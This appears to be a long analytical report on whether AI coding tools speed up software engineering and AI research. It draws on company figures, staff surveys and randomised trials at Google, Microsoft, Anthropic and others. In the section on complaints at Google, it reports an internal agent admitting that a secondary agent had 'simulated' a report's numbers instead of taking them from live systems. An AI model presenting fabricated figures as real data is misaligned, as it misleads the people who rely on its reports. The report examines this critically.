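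The model's weak point is its input, the increase in lines of code. Kwa assumes that the new lines are worth as much as the old ones and that researchers divide their time sensibly, but gives reasons to doubt both. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines (95% confidence interval) on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy (a rough central value), the real increase is 4.4-fold and the Cobb–Douglas gain falls to 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and much of it is barely useful.

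Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. Rush reckons that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, engineers produce only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would give a gain of about 1.6 under Kwa's formula. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise in output, because the newer models aren't much wordier than their predecessors. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level. That is a fair answer on wordiness, but it doesn't address barely useful code, which gets easier to produce as the models improve. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 therefore looks somewhat high.

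Anthropic could narrow the range by asking a model to delete as many lines as possible from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do, then comparing how much of each is left.

Even a correct figure for researchers' output would overstate the pace of AI progress, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. By this rule, a 2.8-fold increase in labour with the same computing power makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is roughly compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later put the pace at about twice its earlier level, though Anthropic redacted most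 of the key evidence.

### Google DeepMind

AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Despite AI's large share of the code, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

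AI can write most of the code while people remain involved in most of the changes. In the invented week above, AI wrote 76% of the lines, and the engineer was involved in all five changes. She still had to decide what each change should do and check that it worked as intended, which takes time however quickly AI writes the code.

A steady rate of progress doesn't prove that AI made no difference. If improvements get harder to find, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI to keep up its old pace.

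Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. AI may have begun to matter more since the report, or he may have meant that it contributed to progress without raising the overall rate. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because, unlike his remark, it compares progress with an earlier trend.

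OpenAI makes a more cautious claim from similar evidence. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. A November sequel with the same title covers lines of code changed, research experiments and an index of model capabilities. This is better than publishing lines alone, because readers can see whether capabilities rise with the amount of code changed.

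### When the share becomes a target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Semafor reports that Meta was aiming for a level of AI-generated code similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. Meta's employees have also had a leaderboard that ranks them by token use, which is how much text they and their AI tools exchange. Google has made AI use part of performance reviews.

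An engineer under this kind of pressure can improve her numbers without getting more done. If her firm counts accepted characters, she can accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. If it counts merged lines, she can merge the agent's overlong tests without trimming them. If it counts code changes with any AI help, she needs only one accepted suggestion in each. Token counts are even easier to inflate, since an agent that fails repeatedly before solving a problem uses more tokens than one that solves it on the first attempt.

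Engineers can raise the share of code that AI writes without being dishonest. Redwood Research points out that staff at an AI company may use AI as much as they can to learn how to use it well, or to test their employer's product. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one incentive to pad the code.

A target can still be useful to a firm whose engineers have never tried a coding agent and wouldn't do so unprompted. But the AI-written share of code then partly measures compliance with the target. If Meta reaches its goal, outsiders won't know how much engineers used AI because it helped them and how much because the company had set a goal.

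A Google employee told 404 Media, a technology news site, that staff feel pushed to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. The employee said they could easily generate 100 individual tasks with AI, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as it always had.

### Complaints at Google

In May 2026, a month after Pichai's announcement, Google employees were mocking the company's AI tools on Memegen, an internal message board. 404 Media saw dozens of these posts, and one employee estimated that colleagues had shared between several hundred and several thousand in the past year. Several were about Jetski, Google's internal AI coding tool. One post showed an exchange in which an employee asked Jetski where the numbers in a report had come from, and it answered that a secondary agent had "simulated" them instead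 of taking them from live systems. More than 400 people upvoted the post.

Another meme contrasts the cheerful author of a huge AI-written change with the haunted colleagues who have to review it. An employee made a similar complaint to 404 Media, saying that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code but that everything else had become one, including company-wide testing, build times and human review. If the employee is right, this helps explain how AI could write most of DeepMind's code without a clear gain in speed.

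Memes are poor evidence of how common a fault is, because satisfied engineers have little reason to post them, but they are better evidence that the fault occurs. Replying to 404 Media, Google's spokesperson didn't dispute the faults, and said the company encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools and uses their feedback to improve them.

In April, people argued publicly about whether Google's engineers were using agents much at all. Steve Yegge, a programmer who used to work at Google, cited a friend who had been a technical director there for about 20 years. Yegge claimed that Google had the same level of AI adoption as the tractor maker John Deere (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wrote that about 20% of engineers were heavy users of agents, 20% refused to use AI, and the other 60% still relied on chat tools or something similar.

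A reply on Google's behalf said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week, and that they had custom models and systems for running several agents at once. Another reply called Yegge's post "completely false". A week later, Yegge wrote that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly backed the original claim.

Google's figure is stronger evidence than one friend's impression, and it makes it unlikely that most of the company's engineers use only chat. Tabachnyk and colleagues' study of Transform Code covered 54,000 Google engineers in 2024. If Google still has about that many, roughly three-quarters of them use an agent each week. But Yegge's 20% referred to heavy users, and Google gave no figure for those. Weekly users include both engineers who ask an agent for one small fix and those who keep several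 agents running all day.

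## Time savings that engineers report

An engineer can use a coding agent every day without finishing her work any sooner. The easiest way for a firm to find out whether the tool helps is to ask her how much longer she thinks the work would have taken without it. Her estimate is called perceived time saved.

Measured time savings, unlike reported ones, are calculated from recorded times for work with and without the tool. Satisfaction is different from time saved, because an engineer may like a tool that makes her work less tiring but no faster. Output, such as the number of code changes she merges, can rise without any time saved if she works longer hours.

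### What the engineer has to imagine

Suppose the engineer from the invoice example fixes the date in 40 minutes with an agent's help. To say how much time she saved, she has to guess how long the fix would have taken her alone, including time spent reading documentation and making mistakes. She can't check her guess by repeating the work without the agent, because she already knows the fix.

A question about a whole week is harder for an engineer to answer, because she also has to decide which work to count. Say she works 40 hours, spending 38 on planned work that would have taken 45 without AI and two on a dashboard that would have taken 15. The total without AI would have been 60 hours, so she could say that AI made her 50% more productive. But she wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI, and on the planned work alone the gain is 18%. If she thinks the dashboard was worth three hours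 of her ordinary work, her 40 hours produced as much value as 48 hours without AI, a gain of 20%.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording of the question. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers but didn't. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

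The time savings that engineers report also depend on when the work counts as finished. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skips the checking and finishes in six. The second analyst seems to have saved more time but leaves the errors for someone else to deal with. With code, that person may be a reviewer or whoever is on call when the service fails. An engineer may not yet know about such errors when filling in a survey.

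### IBM and Zoominfo

In mid-2024 IBM released a general-purpose version of its watsonx Code Assistant to its own staff, and more than 12,000 developers adopted it. Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 669 survey responses for *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, in two rounds that began in May and July 2024. Most came from developers in a training programme that included the survey. The team also ran 15 usability sessions, in which people spent about 40 minutes using the assistant on small programming tasks.

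IBM's respondents used a seven-point scale to rate whether the assistant made their work slower or faster, which the researchers coded from −3 to +3. IBM didn't ask them for hours or percentages. The average was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.69), a small gain. Ratings for ease and quality were slightly higher, at 0.78 and 0.66. The speed ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so many respondents must have reported no gain or a loss.

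Weisz and colleagues report that 42.6% of respondents felt the assistant made them less effective, but that figure includes everyone whose average answer to four statements about benefits, such as feeling more productive, was neutral or lower. This overstates the harm, because respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed with any of the statements didn't report becoming less effective. For privacy reasons the researchers had no telemetry, so they couldn't compare answers with actual use.

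Zoominfo, which sells data on businesses and their staff, began giving GitHub Copilot to its more than 400 developers in September 2023, after a two-week trial with 126 of them. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90% of survey respondents said Copilot reduced the time their tasks took, with a median reduction of 20%. If that estimate were accurate for all their work, they could do 25% more in the same hours, but only 63% said they completed more tasks in each planning period.

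The company also reports a net satisfaction score of 72%, which is the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. This score doesn't confirm the time saving, because people can like a tool for other reasons. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), which draws on answers from 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon, notes that earlier surveys hadn't reported how answers to different questions like these correlate.

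Bakal and colleagues used acceptance rate at Zoominfo as a substitute for engineers' opinions, because GitHub's researchers had found that it predicted perceived productivity better than the alternatives did. The 33% rate at Zoominfo is therefore not an independent check on what engineers report either.

Larger claims can also depend on who answers. In the survey that Vukovic and colleagues ran in May 2025, 44 of the 57 respondents reported a productivity gain of at least 25%. Only 45 people answered the question about the size of the gain, so all but one of those who answered reported a gain that large, and the other 12 respondents' answers are unknown.

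### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. From memory, they put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%.

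When Anthropic asked its employees about time and output separately for each kind of task, they generally reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Their working time doesn't seem to have fallen by a third, as a 50% gain in productivity would allow for the same amount of work. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. A few took longer because they kept working on problems they would once have abandoned.

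Employees also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, including dashboards and small repairs that nobody had found time for. Such work could account for nearly half of the reported gain. If all these percentages refer to output, employees now produce 150 units of work for every 100 they used to produce, and about 24 of those 150 are work they would otherwise have skipped. This extra work can be useful, but valuing it by the time it would have taken by hand overstates its benefit, as with the dashboard above.

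In the interviews, some engineers also feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One person described coming to work "to put myself out of a job". Others missed colleagues who now took their questions to Claude first, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often. About half said their collaboration with teammates hadn't changed.

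Anthropic acknowledges that its survey may be biased in Claude's favor. The responses weren't anonymous, and all the respondents worked for the company that sells Claude. About half of them answered an open invitation on internal message channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. The company says the reported gain roughly matches a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. But counts of pull requests can include the same extra, less valuable work, so the match isn't strong evidence that employees judged their time savings correctly.

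### A test of self-report

METR tested such judgements in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 experienced open-source developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

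The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger because the follow-up missed some developers and tasks.

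Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part in METR's trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation. Timing the work became harder too, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial method "now unreliable".

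The refusals show that developers value AI, but not necessarily that it saves as much time as they think. In the original trial, some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards despite having been slower with AI. The median respondent to METR's 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and the answers varied enormously.

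The original trial is still the best test of whether developers can judge the time they save. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but they were wrong about the difference AI made. Screen recordings suggest one reason this difference is hard to notice. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking the results. Engineers may remember avoiding typing better than they remember reading the agent's output.

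Even this trial relied on developers to report their own working time, though those reports could be checked against the recordings. Lijo's re-analysis of the same data finds a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average. It also shows that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks, a wide range because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. Despite the average slowdown, a developer who remembers a task going quickly with AI may well be right about that task.

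Anthropic objects that its employees avoid giving Claude the kind of work that slowed METR's developers, such as work in large codebases they already know well. This is a reasonable argument for expecting larger gains at Anthropic, but a weaker defence of the survey, because METR's developers could also choose not to use AI on tasks where they expected it not to help. They mostly used it anyway, and still thought it had saved them time.

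METR knows of no other study that compared perceived and measured gains for the same developers. Developers using agents from 2026 might misjudge their gains by a quite different amount. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey may still have overestimated past gains, however. They thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial that found a slowdown was under way. They were different people answering a different question, so both results could be right. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the trial.

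### The staff survey in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to help judge whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued, based mainly on answers from 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

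METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. METR objects to the small sample and to the answer choices. The lowest choice was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance had to give the same answer as one who saw none. METR would have included an option for chances below 1%.

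The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a danger level in Anthropic's safety policy. The label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees who wanted to please Anthropic had a reason to answer that Claude couldn't do their job, even though the same motive might lead them to overstate how much time it saves them.

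Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, though it warned that people may find a worrying answer harder to defend in conversation than to give in a survey. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

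METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. The correction would not resolve the problems with the sample size, the coarse answers or the framing. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. For the later Mythos model, Anthropic reported a poll of 130 people.

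### What surveys can establish

Surveys are more useful when they ask engineers what they did, because engineers then don't have to imagine working without AI. They also rely less on memory if they are asked soon after the work, and Microsoft's *Dear Diary* (2024) combined diaries with a randomised trial.

IBM asked its developers what they had used the assistant for in the previous two weeks. The most common uses were explaining code (71.9%) and answering general programming questions (68.5%), while 55.6% had used it to generate code. Counting only accepted code would therefore miss the two most common uses. At Anthropic, 55% of respondents used Claude for debugging every day and 42% used it to understand existing code. The mix of tasks in transcripts of employees' Claude Code sessions was roughly similar, which makes these answers more credible.

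Engineers interviewed at Anthropic also described how they choose what to hand over to AI. They favour work that is boring, easy to check or unlikely to cause much damage if it goes wrong, and mostly keep design decisions themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. But these habits change quickly. Planning and design rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use between February and August 2025.

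Developers may be able to predict which tasks AI will speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speedup across all the tasks in METR's follow-up, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The follow-up's selection problems affect this result too, but it suggests that engineers' guesses can help them choose between tasks even when they misjudge the hours saved.

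Complaints can be more informative than ratings because they point to particular faults. An IBM developer working on the Db2 database said the assistant knew little about the database's internals, and developers at Zoominfo found that Copilot struggled with logic specific to their business. Others at IBM found it burdensome to check answers they couldn't trust. Two mentioned being embarrassed about using AI-generated code, and one of them refused to include any in pull requests, where colleagues would see it.

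## Randomised trials inside companies

A randomised trial lets a firm measure how much time AI saves its engineers instead of relying on their guesses. Several companies ran such trials between 2022 and 2024, testing code completion and similar editor features. These tools are all older than today's coding agents, so the effects may have changed a great deal since.

In some of these trials, all the engineers do the same task, half of them with AI, and the researchers time them. This shows how much the tool speeds up that task when people use it, but not whether they finish more work over a month. In other trials, the firm gives some engineers access to the tool and leaves them to their ordinary jobs. This measures real output, but many of those engineers may never open the tool.

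### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Suppose a firm with 200 engineers picks 100 of them at random and emails them an offer of a completion tool. Forty accept and 60 ignore the email. Over the next three months, the 100 engineers offered the tool merge an average of 5.2 changes a week each, and the other 100 merge 5.0. The effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect, is 0.2 changes a week per engineer, or 4%. A manager who plans to buy licences and announce them by email should expect a similar effect.

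The firm may also want to know how much the tool helped the 40 people who used it. Comparing them with the 60 who didn't would be a mistake, because the 40 may have been keener or busier to begin with. But if the offer made no difference to the 60, the 40 users must account for the whole gap between the two groups of 100. That gap is 20 changes a week in total, which comes to 0.5 for each user:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in take-up = 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 changes a week

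This is about 10% of an engineer's usual output. It applies only to the people the offer persuaded, and the other 60 might have gained more or less. The calculation also fails if the offer affects engineers who don't use the tool, for instance by giving them more of the users' changes to review.

Dividing by 0.4 increases the uncertainty as well as the estimated effect. If the 95% confidence interval for the effect of being offered the tool runs from −0.1 to 0.5 changes a week, the interval for the effect of using it runs from −0.25 to 1.25. When take-up is low, even a trial of thousands of engineers can produce an imprecise estimate.

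### Google's timed task

In the summer of 2024, Paradis and colleagues timed 96 full-time Google engineers on a task. All had worked there for at least a year, knew C++ and had some experience with data logging. Everyone received training in three features of Google's code editor: code completion, Smart Paste, and an assistant that edits code from typed instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned 48 engineers to do the task with the features switched on and 48 to do it with them switched off.

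Each engineer started with an unfinished code change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to add a service that recorded a fake product's messages in Google's internal file storage. They had to read unfamiliar code, write new code, and update the build, data-structure and test files until every test passed. The researchers based the task on a simpler one from an earlier experiment with freelancers, but wanted it to be closer to ordinary work at Google.

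Ninety-three of the 96 engineers finished. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The researchers tested the difference on the logarithms of the times so that a few very slow engineers would not dominate the result. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = .038).

Their best estimate of the effect is larger, at 21% less time. It comes from a regression that adjusts for each engineer's seniority, daily hours of programming and experience with AI tools. The regression predicts the logarithm of the time taken, and its coefficient for AI is −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.03. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the ratio of time with AI to time without it:

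| | Coefficient | Time with AI ÷ time without | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | −0.24 | 0.79 | 21% less |
| One end of the interval | −0.51 | 0.60 | 40% less |
| Other end of the interval | 0.03 | 1.03 | 3% more |

The 21% and the p-value of .038 come from different calculations. The 21% is the adjusted estimate, and its p-value is .086, above the usual threshold of .05. Its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect.

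The adjustment matters because, by chance, 44% of engineers in the AI group programmed for five hours a day or more, compared with 28% of the others. These engineers took about 32% less time on the task, after allowing for whether they had AI, so some of the raw gap between the groups probably came from this imbalance. AI most likely still saved a moderate amount of time, but 96 engineers were too few to tell a small saving from a large one.

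The trial also had too few participants to show who benefits most. Paradis and colleagues suggest that senior engineers may gain more from AI than junior ones, but the p-value for that difference is .706, so the data provide almost no support for this. The researchers checked that the code passed the tests but did not otherwise examine its quality.

### The freelancers' web server

The effect was much larger in the earlier experiment. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, to write a small web server in JavaScript. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* reports that, among those who finished, the group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161. The reduction was 55.8%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The Copilot group worked 2.3 times as fast, whereas Google's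 21% reduction in time corresponds to 1.27 times as fast.

Paradis and colleagues think the difference most likely comes from the participants, because freelancers probably vary more in skill and experience than Google's engineers do. The task seems at least as good an explanation. The freelancers started from a bare skeleton, with twelve tests they could see, and had no company systems to learn. A toy web server is also a common exercise, and Copilot's model had been trained on public code. Peng and colleagues paid $160 to anyone who finished within half an hour and $20 to those who took more than two and a half hours, so participants had a strong reason to accept code once it passed the tests.

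*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, finds the same pattern in other jobs, with typical productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. It also reports that more than 70% of the experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks. Still, the two coding trials may disagree less than their headline results suggest, because both confidence intervals include savings from 21% to 40%.

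Peng and colleagues also asked the freelancers who had used Copilot how much it had raised their productivity. Their average estimate was 35%, far below the measured gain, whereas the developers in METR's later trial overestimated theirs. The freelancers without Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration and also estimated that it would have made them 35% more productive. The freelancers who used the tool for an hour or so seem to have learned very little about how much time it saved.

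### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports a 26% increase in completed tasks from three much larger access trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies designed and ran the trials, as the economist Mert Demirer stressed to MIT Sloan. Demirer and five co-authors, two of them at Microsoft, analysed the data. They counted each pull request as one completed task.

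Microsoft's trial began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The company emailed about half of the developers inviting them to sign up for Copilot, and only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. After two reminders in February 2023, take-up reached 42.5%. Accenture ran its trial in Southeast Asia from July to December 2023. It added a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams, and more than 60% of the developers with access adopted the tool. The manufacturer invited all of its developers in random order in the autumn of 2023, so the comparison ended after only about six weeks, when the last invitations went out.

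| Firm | Developers analysed | Increase in pull requests among users | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval | Weight in the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% | 100% |

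The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance alone, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. To calculate the combined figure, the economists weighted each firm in proportion to 1 ÷ (standard error)². The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but received only 6% of the weight because its comparison was so short. Microsoft received nearly two-thirds of the weight and is the only firm whose own interval excludes zero.

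Pull requests are also a noisy measure, because most developers complete none in a typical week. Before the trials, developers averaged 0.86 a week at Microsoft and 0.13 (about one every eight weeks) at Accenture. Accenture's developers change clients' live systems, and each pull request has to pass several stages of review.

To handle the low take-up, the economists used a more elaborate version of the division above, which also allows for differences between developers and between weeks. They gave more weight to the weeks when take-up differed most between the two groups. At Microsoft, this meant giving more weight to March 2023, after the reminders and before the control group got access. In the autumn of 2022, hardly anyone in either group was using Copilot, so any difference in their output would have been almost entirely noise.

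The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on the weighting. Without it, Microsoft's estimate falls from 27% to 11% (standard error 25 points), and the combined estimate falls from 26% to 19% (standard error 15 points), with a confidence interval that includes zero. If Copilot improved during the trial, the weighting also gives more weight to the months when it was better. The registry entry for *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* lists the trials as already completed, so it can't show whether the economists planned the weighting before they saw the data.

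In their first public account, in March 2024, Cui and colleagues reported gains of 13–22% at Microsoft and 8–9% at Accenture, depending on the method, but called the estimates "not very precise". The gains were statistically significant only when the analysis gave more weight to the weeks with the biggest differences in take-up. The later paper reports higher estimates for both firms. Adding the manufacturer can't explain the increase, because the economists estimated each firm's effect separately.

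Offering developers Copilot had a much smaller effect than using it did. Before the control groups got access, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9% at Microsoft and 9.4% at Accenture. The combined figure is 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Microsoft's figure is low mainly because few developers used the tool for most of that period. The economists warn managers not to assume that take-up will stay so low.

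A difference-in-differences comparison, which doesn't rely on the random assignment, gives a combined gain of only 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. At Accenture, though, the same method gives 53%, about three times the trial's estimate. The non-random comparison looks far more precise than the randomised one, but it can overstate or understate the effect because developers chose when to adopt the tool.

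Paradis and colleagues say that Google's 21% "aligns with" the 26% from these trials, but the two figures measure different things. Google timed a single task, whereas the trials counted pull requests per week, which also depend on meetings, planning, reviews and waiting. If engineers spend half their week on work like Google's task and AI cuts the time it takes by 21%, they would save about 10% of the week and could finish about 12% more, other things being equal. For the two results to agree, AI would also have to help with much of the rest of the week, or one of the estimates would have to be fairly inaccurate, which both intervals are wide enough to allow.

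The economists also conclude that less experienced developers gained more, which they could test only with Microsoft's data. Developers there with below-median time at the company completed an estimated 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% for longer-serving colleagues. The estimates were 40% for junior grades and 7% for senior ones. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = .21 and p = .13). There is firmer evidence that newer developers were more likely to try Copilot, as 82% of them eventually did, compared with 72% of the others. Peng and colleagues also found signs of larger gains among less experienced freelancers, and the results at Ant Group suggested the same pattern. Code completion probably helped newer developers more, but how much more is unclear.

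Accenture had started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it when the company laid off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot users completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. This estimate is too imprecise to suggest that Copilot did harm, and nobody had recorded when the control group began using Copilot. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

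### Three weeks of diaries at Microsoft

Microsoft ran another access trial in the summer of 2023, mainly to learn how using Copilot changed engineers' opinions of AI. *Dear Diary* reports that the researchers let existing Copilot users continue using it and randomly divided the rest into two groups, balanced by gender and by how much people already liked and trusted AI coding tools. For three weeks, one group used Copilot and the other agreed to avoid generative AI for coding.

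At the end of each working day, everyone received a message asking for a short diary entry about what they did and how productive they felt. Engineers with Copilot also described how they had used it, while the control group described how they might have used it. The researchers collected 1,235 entries, along with telemetry from the three weeks of the trial and the six weeks before it. The main analysis covers 35 engineers who received Copilot, 29 in the control group and 42 existing users.

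The telemetry showed no statistically significant effect on pull requests, code changes or time spent in development tools. Copilot may still have had an effect. Microsoft's earlier trial, with about 1,500 developers over many months, only just detected a gain of 27%, so three weeks with 64 engineers had little chance of detecting one that size. According to the diaries, many engineers in the Copilot group barely wrote code during those weeks because they were planning, on call or on holiday, which may also help explain the result.

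A quarter of the Copilot group reported never using AI tools, and a quarter of the control group reported trying them. The researchers excluded these people, which left a comparison of users with non-users but weakened the randomisation, because people who ignore a tool, or break an agreement to get one, probably differ from their colleagues. The researchers had tried to balance the groups by gender, but after the exclusions women made up 10 of the 35 engineers in the Copilot group and only 3 of the 29 in the control group. In the three-company study, by contrast, control-group developers who got Copilot early stayed in the analysis.

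Opinions changed more than output did. In the Copilot group, average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust didn't change significantly. Among all engineers who answered the first survey, regular Copilot users were about twice as likely as the others to find AI tools useful (86% against 44%), but no more likely to trust the code.

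These increases come from comparing the same people before and after the trial, so they could partly reflect other events that summer. Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose by almost the same amount in both groups, so something other than the trial clearly affected that answer. The researchers guess that constant news about AI had made engineers more aware of what it couldn't do.

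The diaries show how engineers could like Copilot without trusting it. One engineer had used it to generate unique identifiers for entries in a configuration file, but the next time it copied an identifier from a neighbouring entry. The engineer wrote that Copilot wouldn't save time if they couldn't rely on it. Others enjoyed using it instead of searching the web, or found that even a wrong suggestion gave them a better idea. When the researchers asked engineers how Copilot had changed how they worked, the most common answer was that it saved time or made them more productive. The telemetry could neither confirm nor rule out these benefits.

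### Why firms struggle to run such trials now

All of these access trials depended on people who didn't yet have AI tools and were willing to wait for them, and such people soon became hard to find. Microsoft ended its first trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. According to the online appendix to *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, the length of each trial depended partly on how far the organisers could persuade managers to postpone giving everyone access. By the time of the diary trial, the researchers saw only "a small window of opportunity" to find engineers who had never used Copilot.

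A trial loses most of its statistical power when the control group finds its own AI tools. In the invented firm above, 40% of one group used the tool and nobody in the other did, so the offer raised the first group's average output by 0.2 changes a week. Suppose instead that 90% of the first group and 80% of the second use AI. Take-up then differs by only 10 percentage points, and if each user still gains 0.5 changes a week, the gap in average output shrinks to 0.05. The firm would need about 16 times as many engineers to measure this gap equally well, because it is a quarter of the size and the sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

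A firm could instead take the tool away from a random group of engineers. Heilman and colleagues rejected this at Microsoft, and the output lost when a tool is removed can differ a good deal from the output gained by having it. Suppose an engineer merged 5.0 changes a week before she had AI and 5.5 with it. After two years she has forgotten some commands and library functions, so she merges only 4.6 in the weeks after she loses the tool. The measured benefit would be 0.9 changes a week, although she had gained only 0.5. If she quietly switched to another company's assistant, the trial might show no benefit.

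Firms can still randomise the order in which engineers get a new tool. The manufacturer did this with Copilot, and a company could do the same with a new coding agent, though the comparison ends when the last group gets access. Six weeks may be too short for people to learn to use an agent well.

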